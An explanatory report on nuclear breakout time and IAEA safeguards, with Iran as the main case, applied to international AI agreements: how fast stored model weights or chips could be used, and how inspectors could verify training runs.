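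There are good reasons to measure breakout time up to the point when a state has enough enriched uranium for a bomb, rather than when it has built one. Enrichment is relatively easy to observe and measure, because it takes many machines and inspectors can weigh their output. Warhead work can go on in ordinary-looking workshops, and the IAEA has no routine mandate to look for it. Once the uranium has been secretly moved to one of those workshops, other governments may not know where to send inspectors or what to bomb.

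The 90% figure is partly a convention. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as material that could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment, though a bomb made with less enriched uranium would be larger and heavier. By that standard, a state with enough uranium at 60% needs no further enrichment to make a bomb.

The start of a state's move toward a bomb is harder to observe than the end. A leader's decision may leave no trace, so inspectors might notice nothing until the first physical step, such as technicians re-piping centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium. If the state has a lawful reason for some of its preparations, it can finish them before it breaks any rule, which gives other countries less warning.

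### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and was allowed to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, all of its oldest type. It also reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67%. American officials expected these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and to keep it there for a decade.

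A simple calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much effort it takes to separate the isotopes. Breakout time is then roughly

**breakout time = work still needed for one bomb ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year.**

An old Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% purity takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.67%.

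| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work they can do in a year | 9,000 SWU | 4,550 SWU |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Work needed for one bomb | 1,500 SWU | 4,400 SWU |
| Breakout time | 2 months | 11 to 12 months |

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had far more low-enriched uranium than it needed for one bomb, so most of the enrichment work was already done. Under the deal's 300 kg limit, it would have run out about a quarter of the way to enough material for a bomb and had to enrich natural uranium for the rest. The official estimates of how long this would take also included time to rearrange the centrifuges, which this calculation leaves out.

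Losing enriched uranium lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, more than losing centrifuges did. Having fewer centrifuges halved the enrichment Iran could do in a year, but having a smaller stock of uranium almost tripled the enrichment it still needed for a bomb. Enriched uranium is in effect stored work, as a model's weights store the work of training it.

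The deal let Iran store most of the centrifuges it removed instead of destroying them. They were kept under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and Iran could have reinstalled them. The limits were also temporary. Carlson pointed out that if Iran expanded its programme when the 15-year restrictions ended, other countries would face the same problem again.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. Going from 60% to weapons-grade uranium, at about 90%, takes only 1% or 2% of the work needed to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one or two weeks.

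### Detection and response

A long breakout time is useful only if other countries find out early and do something. The design rule for an agreement is therefore

**breakout time > detection time + response time.**

Detection time runs from the first violation until inspectors or intelligence agencies discover it and convince their governments. Response time covers everything that follows, including arguments over the evidence, negotiations, sanctions and, at worst, an attack. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could visit Natanz every day, so they might have spotted a violation there within days or weeks, leaving governments most of a year to respond. With a breakout time of two months and monthly inspections, governments could have had as little as one month to respond.

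The IAEA's own goals are less demanding. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It estimates how long the state would need to turn that material into bomb components, and sets its inspection goals accordingly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
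| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Plutonium or uranium that is already in metal form would take only 7 to 10 days.

These estimates assume that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA aims for a detection time roughly equal to the time needed to make the components. An alarm that met this goal could come when the components were almost ready or already finished, which would leave no time to respond. The goals make more sense as a way to deter cheating,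 since a state can't be sure that inspectors won't arrive earlier.

Response time is the hardest part of the rule to plan for. The 2015 deal tried to shorten it by letting any participant restore UN sanctions in about a month without a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this power only in August 2025. The IAEA had reported Iran's 60% enrichment almost as soon as it began in 2021, but Israel and the United States did not attack until four years later. Levite and Dalton find that governments tend to procrastinate in such cases because they hope for better information and fear that an attack would delay the programme only briefly and persuade the state to build a bomb. Even a year of warning may therefore be too little.

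### Sneak-out

The calculation for the 2015 deal assumed that Iran would use plants that inspectors knew about. In a sneak-out, a state makes its material at undeclared sites. Levite and Dalton expect this to take longer than open breakout because the state has to hide its work, but think it would be very hard to estimate how much longer. The extra time may not give others more warning. If inspectors find the secret plant a week before it has made enough uranium for a bomb, they have a week's warning, even if the state spent years on the plant.

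Discovering a state's preparations for a bomb doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped from building one. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States found that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa was not then in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. Both countries pressed it to stop, and it did not carry out a test, but it went on to build a handful of bombs in secret.

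The limits in the 2015 Iran deal worked directly against breakout. To guard against sneak-out, the deal also gave inspectors access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts, so they could notice if centrifuges went missing. An agreement that covers only declared sites gives a state a reason to move its forbidden work elsewhere.

### Iran's unaccounted uranium

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

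The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. According to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026), it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

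Most of this uranium probably still exists. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stock had likely survived the June strikes, and in March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown vehicles regularly using the tunnel entrance. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels in February, but Iran refused. At the end of that month, the United States and Israel attacked again.

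By June 2026 the IAEA could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. It had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. Its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges had lapsed earlier, because since February 2021 it had not had access to the workshops that make and test them.

When the IAEA sent governments a further report on November 13, inspectors still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but inspectors had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

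Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. At an IAEA board meeting six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret whatever it plans to do with it, because an inspection report could help an enemy choose targets.

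Outsiders can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with much confidence because they don't know how much enriched uranium it has or how many of its centrifuges work. Its damaged plants may be unable to enrich anything. But raising uranium from 60% to 90% takes so little work that, by common estimates of their output, fewer than 200 of Iran's newer centrifuges could produce enough for one bomb in about a month. A plant of that size would be fairly easy to hide. The strikes reduced Iran's ability to break out at known sites, but they also ended the inspections that would have given warning.

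### Do breakout estimates mislead?

In June 2025, Israel and the United States argued that Iran's stock of uranium was bringing it too close to a bomb. The IAEA, looking at the same stock, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, as Murphy reports. A breakout estimate could not have settled the disagreement, because it measures how long a state would need to build a bomb after deciding to, not whether it will decide to.

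RSIS considers it a serious flaw that the IAEA does not assess intent. Chew argues that Japan, which enriches uranium and has a reprocessing plant, has as much latent capacity to build a bomb as any state but has no intention of building one. He wants the IAEA to assess intent as well as capacity, using intelligence and knowledge of a country's politics and region, and he thinks weakening a state's desire for the bomb matters more than restricting its technology.

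Levite and Dalton agree that estimates based on material alone can be "very misleading", but they attribute this more to what the estimates leave out. A state might have plenty of uranium and no working warhead design, or the reverse. Estimators also have biases. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible, while foreign experts tend to judge a programme by how their own countries built bombs decades ago. Leaders have good reasons to lie about whether they intend to build a bomb, and some may not have decided.

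They propose examining instead whether a programme makes sense as a civilian one. An analyst would ask whether the amount of enrichment fits the reactors it is supposed to supply, whether separate activities together form a known route to a bomb, and whether the programme has the usual features of a peaceful one, such as normal safety arrangements. Iran's 60% uranium fails the first test. Levite is a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission and so not a neutral observer of Iran, but Grossi has also pointed out that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

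Intent matters when deciding whether to bomb a country, but it is a poor basis for an agreement's limits because it can change much faster than a country can build centrifuges. In Chew's own example, Japan's prime minister announced in 2025 that her government would re-examine its long-standing principles against nuclear weapons. Japan is probably still far from wanting a bomb, but a treaty meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on that. Breakout estimates are suitable for deciding how many centrifuges to allow, because that decision depends on how much warning others would get if the state's intentions changed. They become misleading when politicians treat a short breakout time as evidence that a state is about to build a bomb.

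### Applying the breakout rule to AI

The NPT's approach would suit much of the AI industry. An agreement could permit chips under inspection, as the NPT permits centrifuges, and limit how much forbidden work they could do in a given time. For a state that has never trained the forbidden model, a breakout estimate would resemble the one for Iran. It would divide the computation needed for training by the computation the state's chips can do in a year. Better training methods would keep reducing the computation needed, so negotiators would have to revise the limits far more often than for uranium.

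This approach fits stored model weights less well because a finished model needs only chips and software to run, while low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment and even 90% enriched uranium needs a warhead. By Levite and Dalton's definition, the model's owner is past the threshold and closer to Pakistan in the 1990s, which kept finished weapon parts in separate places. An agreement that reduced a party's chips but left its stored models alone would be like a deal that removed Iran's centrifuges but let it keep finished bomb cores.

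Uranium is also easier for inspectors to account for than model weights because it cannot be copied. If Iran readmits the IAEA, inspectors can weigh and sample the uranium they find, compare it with the 440.9 kg on record and work out how much is missing, although some of it may be under rubble. This would partly make up for the time they were unable to inspect. Inspectors who lost track of a model's weights for even one afternoon could not do the same, because finding the weights would not show whether someone had copied them.

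## How quickly could a stored AI model be put to use?

A party that had stored an AI model could have it running within minutes if suitable chips and software were ready. A party that had only chips would first have to train a model, which takes months for a frontier model. This difference would shrink during an agreement if parties kept buying chips and developers learned to train models with less computation.

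### A worked example

Analysts can estimate breakout time for AI much as they do for uranium:

**breakout time = computation still needed ÷ computation the party's chips can do in a day.**

Suppose an agreement forbids a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a party has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish training in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

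The finished model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a single disk. A machine that reads 10 gigabytes per second loads them in 100 seconds.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one uses 100 billion, a token takes about 200 billion operations, because each parameter involves one multiplication and one addition. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training one. At only 10% of full speed, 1,000 chips would produce about 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 copies of the model, each working on its own task at 50 tokens a second. The party needs far fewer copies of the files, because each set of loaded weights can serve many tasks at once.

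Most of these round numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the official speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice the speed of the chip in the example. When Nvidia reported how many AI agents its newer systems could serve, it used speeds of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent.

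The example's 100,000 chips are few by current standards. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Even at the example's lower speed per chip, it could finish the run in about ten days. But the newest models have probably taken more computation to train than Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, a frontier run now takes about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take Colossus 2 more than three months and the example's 100,000 chips four years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

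### Four starting points

The party's breakout time depends mainly on how much of the training it has already done.

| What the party has | Computation still needed | Chips used | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 145 days |
| A checkpoint saved 90% of the way through training | 5 × 10²⁵ | 100,000 | 14 days |
| A permitted model trained with a tenth of the computation | 4.5 to 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 130 to 145 days |
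| Finished weights | None | 1,000 | Under 2 minutes to load |

The figure of 145 days is optimistic because a party with only chips also needs data, training code and people who know how to keep a large run going. It would also have to take the chips away from other work. One very large run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A government could get more chips by pooling those of several companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a national project could carry out a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, instead of the end of the decade.

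A party without a data centre would have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt sites generally take about two years. Based on the four-month figure, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement, so that a party could leave in time if a state outside the agreement started building. The remaining parties would also rely on that notice as a warning. A party with stored weights could use the notice period to prepare, then start running its model at full scale on the day the period ended.

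A checkpoint from later in training saves more time, but the last stages of training may matter more than their share of the computation suggests. Models first go through a long stage of learning to predict text. Developers then train them further on particular tasks and on reasoning, which is known as post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists findings that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at least on some benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A checkpoint from before post-training could therefore be much weaker than the finished model, even though the party would have done much of the expensive work.

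A weaker permitted model saves less time than one might expect. If it is too small to hold what the forbidden model would learn, the party has to start training again with a larger one. The permitted model can also write code and prepare data, but everyone else allowed to use it has the same help.

A party that once had the stronger model and kept a large collection of its answers could save time by training a new model on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, the 145-day run would take about four days. BERT was tiny by today's standards, and nobody has shown that distillation works as well on a frontier model. Still, an agreement that required parties to delete weights but let them keep the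 outputs would leave them able to recover much of the capability.

The two minutes for finished weights covers only loading. Engineers would also have to free the chips, copy the files to them and check that the model worked properly, which would probably take hours or days. Anthropic had Fable 5 back in service a day after the US government lifted its controls in 2026. The chips would not need a special building. A thousand H100s' worth of computing takes about 1.6 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for a large Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. That is 1% of the power the 100,000-chip training run would draw.

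### More chips

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an agreement stopped large training runs but not chip purchases, the party's 145 days would fall to 48 after one year and 16 after two if its stock of chips tripled every year.

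More chips also let a party run more copies of a stored model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A party that could run 10,000 copies could run 46,000 a year later if its capacity for running agents grew at the same rate as the world's.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by learning the leader's methods. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so Gan assumes that it would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither has visibly broken the agreement.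 Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would find it before the follower caught up if the programme began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

These figures assume that computing power doubles every six months, somewhat faster than it grew in 2025, and that a fourfold increase in computing power only doubles the speed of research. Others expect computing power to matter more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-Chinese deal called Plan A, which would restrain AI software while the two countries went on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates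 that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030 might therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

On Gan's assumption, a 100-fold increase in chips would speed up research tenfold, not 25-fold. Nobody has measured the actual speedup at close to this scale, so the estimate of "less than a day" is very uncertain. But both calculations imply that an agreement that lets chips accumulate gives less warning each year. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) accepts that a failed pause could leave the world worse off for this reason, though its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

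Forethought would rather stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly. This would keep breakout times longer, and governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres. Forethought accepts that the main drawback is safety, because larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones whose reasoning is hidden. New methods are also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects.

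### Better training methods

A party can also break out sooner because training the same capability takes less computation each year. Estimates of how much less vary enormously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put algorithmic progress at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold and a range from no improvement to 50-fold. In February 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. The highest figure, about 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI. That estimate is based on the models that match an existing capability with the least compute, which a party breaking an agreement might want to build, but it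 depends on the author's subjective weighting of different capability levels.

Applied to the example, these rates have the following effect after one year.

| Fall in computation needed | Time with the same chips | Time with three times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 72 days | 24 days |
| 6-fold | 24 days | 8 days |
| 10-fold | 14 days | 5 days |
| 60-fold | 2 days | Under 1 day |

Methods would probably improve more slowly under an agreement that banned large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. The benefit of this change grew with the size of the training run. For very small models, a decade of progress might have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000.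 Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the biggest advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and test. If so, a small secret project would have trouble finding such methods and would gain less from using them.

This evidence is only suggestive. As Ho points out, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from better data, which a party could keep collecting during a pause. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new methods as long as they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a party leaving the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once.

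Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips as methods improved. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate that if efficiency tripled each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Better methods would also make a cap on the size of training runs less effective. Finke notes that progress continues under such a cap because data and algorithms keep improving. If the agreement allowed runs a tenth as large as the one needed for a forbidden model, a party could match that model without breaking the rule after one year if methods improved tenfold a year, or after a little over three years if they improved twofold a year.

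### Improving weights already in storage

A shelved model could also become more capable if its owner retrieved the weights and applied new post-training, which costs much less than training from scratch. For example, the owner could add reasoning training to a model that predates it. Ho notes that there is too little public data to measure how quickly post-training improves.

The owner can also change how it uses the model without changing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that methods applied while a model is running, such as giving it more computation for each answer, can raise its capabilities after training. The owner can connect an old model to search engines and programming tools, or have several copies check one another's work.

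New training would change the cryptographic hash of a stored model's files, but better tools could make the model more capable without changing the hash. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat their assessments of what the model can do, using the best tools available at the time.

Running the model may also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year. A stored model would get only part of this saving, since some of it comes from newer, smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones.

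### What would slow a restart

Running thousands of AI agents efficiently takes specialised software. Each agent builds up a long record of its work, which fills the chips' fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes programs that move part of this record to slower memory or disks and retrieve it when needed. An owner who had stored the weights but not such software could run far fewer copies.

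A capable party could probably put a stored model to use with a few weeks of engineering and some loss of efficiency. Anyone can download good serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, and Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *InferenceMAX™* that the performance of these programs on the same chips improves continuously. A model with an unusual design might need its own code, which after several years might not work on newer chips. An owner keeping the model as a hedge could avoid most of these problems by storing the software with the weights and testing both from time to time.

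Building safeguards can take much longer. About two months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its public release of a model with similar abilities. That delay matters for a company that wants to sell a model to the public, but a government that wanted to use it for cyberattacks or weapons research could skip most of the safeguard work. The government would still be taking a risk if the developer had shelved the model because it behaved unpredictably.

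### How stored models age

As long as developers are free to compete, a stored model soon falls behind the best models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In September 2026 the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a model stored for a year falls about 14 points further behind the leader, more than three times the gap between those two models.

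While a model is in storage, its abilities become available in other models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights had reached the level in cybersecurity that closed models reached six or seven months earlier. By then, an owner who had shelved a leading model in the spring would have had little advantage in cybersecurity over anyone with enough chips to run the downloadable one.

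A freeze on frontier development would keep stored models from becoming outdated, so a model that was a year ahead of its rivals when the agreement was signed could still be a year ahead a decade later. A cap on training runs would only delay this, because permitted models would eventually catch up with the stored ones. The faster they caught up, the less the stockpile would matter, but the cap would also be doing less to limit AI capabilities.

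A stored model keeps its capabilities after newer models surpass it. If it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen when its owner shelved it, it could still do so ten years later, unless defences had improved. Ageing therefore reduces a stored model's competitive value more than its value to someone who wants to cause harm.

### When has a party broken out?

Nuclear analysts usually measure how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A party with finished model weights is already past the equivalent point. For stored models, we therefore have to measure the time until the party uses the model in some way, and the result depends heavily on which use we choose as the end point.

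If breakout ends when a party first uses the stored model, it takes minutes or hours. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice in that time, and governments could not agree on a response. First use is the right end point for a model that could do serious damage with a single copy, for example by guiding the production of a pathogen.

Other dangers arise only when a party runs thousands of copies of a model, for example to do the work of thousands of researchers or to attack many networks at once. In the example, 10,000 copies need 1,000 chips and a million copies need 100,000. A party that already has enough chips might switch them over in a day. An agreement could delay large-scale use by limiting how many chips a party holds, since chips are easier to count than files, or by making it slow to switch chips from permitted to forbidden work.

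Rivals care most about strategic effect, the point at which they can no longer recover from the other party's head start. In Gan's model, if the follower breaks a 36-month pause at the start and nobody responds, it passes the leader's frozen position after 12 months. But the follower then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader resumes work when the pause ends and still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, but not if what matters is reaching the final milestone first.

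For two equally advanced countries, Gan asks how long a secret programme would need to build a decisive lead. Suppose that lead is as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in L months from the start of the pause. The speed of research doubles every year as chips accumulate, so after d months of pause the programme needs

**12 × log₂[1 + (2^(L/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(d/12)] months.**

If L is 12, the programme needs 12 months at the start of the pause, seven after one year and less than four after two. A country that had kept a better model in storage would start with part of the lead.

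The time a stored model would take to have a strategic effect is too uncertain to write into an agreement, and each party would have reasons to argue for a figure that suits it. Large-scale use is a more practical end point, because inspectors can relate it to a number of chips. This end point would not work for a model that is dangerous even as a single copy, since no realistic limit on chips would give other countries time to respond.

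## Can a state show that it is not training a forbidden model?

A state could probably show that its known data centres are not training a forbidden model, but only after one to three years of preparation. It would be harder to show that it has no hidden data centres, especially small ones. The verification methods also cover only training done after inspectors install them, so they cannot provide information about models that a party has already trained.

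### Why training is easier to see than storage

Training a frontier model occupies many chips for months. The run in the earlier worked example would use 100,000 chips for 145 days and draw about 160 megawatts. The chips need very fast links, because groups of chips working on different data must combine their results every few seconds. Builders, electricity companies, chip suppliers and hundreds of engineers would all know something about such a project.

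Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to account for chips. They considered tracking other things that training needs, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. Model weights are also data, so stored models are hard to find for the same reason.

Their methods apply to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They accept that smaller jobs may be dangerous too, but monitoring those would mean intruding on small computing centres and even people's home computers.

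### Four things to check

The framework that Baker and colleagues propose is adapted from one the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Owners of large groups of chips would declare what they have and what they use it for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

- The declared work happened as described. If a developer reports training a certain model on certain data, it really did so.
- The work obeyed the rules. A developer might honestly declare a training run that was over the limit and hope that nobody noticed.
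- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- The state has no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rules.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to pass. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching an unreported job in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their overall chance of catching a careful cheat would be close to 20%. A state could also split a violation between known and hidden sites, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the agreement's limit.

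Inspectors would need to do all this without learning the developer's secrets, because a developer would not hand its weights and training code to a rival government. Most of the proposals therefore use secure computers that examine the files and report little more than whether the files comply.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. One layer relies on the AI chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people.

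### Evidence from the chips

AI chips could record the jobs they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which weights. To deal with hidden data centres, manufacturers could build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive a new licence.

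This layer would show inspectors most clearly what a chip had done. Some of the technology is already on sale in leading chips. Their "confidential computing" feature lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

A government would physically possess the chips and could spend billions of dollars on defeating their security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel has reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in comparable technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Owners often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues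 doubt that the current or next generation of chips will be secure enough.

### Evidence from attached devices

Inspectors could avoid relying on the AI chips by attaching simpler devices, which both sides could examine and take apart.

Network taps record a sample of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced, and a mismatch would suggest a false report or an unreported job. The most thorough taps are not close to ready, because manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chips and would have to redesign them to add a tap. Taps further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less data. None would be much use on encrypted data unless the owner shared the key.

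Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that used more power than their jobs required, and patterns that did not match the kind of work declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while they record the patterns of permitted work. Inspectors would need to see the code again only if the patterns changed. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years, though nobody was trying to disguise the jobs in earlier successes at recognising them from such patterns.

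Sensors are imprecise, which matters more as data centres grow. With a 5% margin of error, the sensors at a site as large as the Colossus 2 data centre could miss the work of 75,000 H100s. At their official speed and the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could finish the training run in the worked example in about three months. Baker and colleagues therefore think sensors would be most useful in the early years of an agreement, before better training methods made even a small amount of unexplained computing dangerous.

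### Evidence from people

Developers publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for the first Gemini models, and these lists probably leave out many data centre workers and suppliers. A government that trained a forbidden model would have to trust many such people to keep it secret.

In a whistleblower programme, employees would regularly meet inspectors in person and could confidentially check some of their employer's declarations. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage them to speak. Inspectors could also interview staff, who might contradict one another even if they had agreed to lie. National intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies.

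These methods need little new technology and could start soonest, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. A government could try to evade them by using a small, carefully vetted team, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and do not think an agreement should depend on evidence from people alone. Syria's case supports their view, since the OPCW learned of most of the suspected chemical weapons sites there only after the government fell.

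Baker and colleagues also list weaker methods that could give inspectors leads, including satellite images, financial audits and checks of building plans for hidden rooms.

### Re-running samples of a training run

Much of this work goes back to a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, and that developers keep enough records to prove how they produced those weights.

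Such a record, called a training transcript, contains the data, the settings, the random starting values and a series of checkpoints. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one in a data centre that both sides trust, repeats the segment of training between them and compares the result with the later one. If a developer had invented a tenth of the segments, an inspector who re-ran 30 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one invented segment. For a run with 1,000 segments, re-running 30 would take 3% of the original computation.

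Re-running a false segment may not reveal that it is false. Even an honest re-run may not match exactly because machines differ slightly, so the check must allow some tolerance, and a developer might construct false checkpoints that fall within it. Later in 2023, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud published further tests for detecting false transcripts, but Baker and colleagues still list this problem as unsolved.

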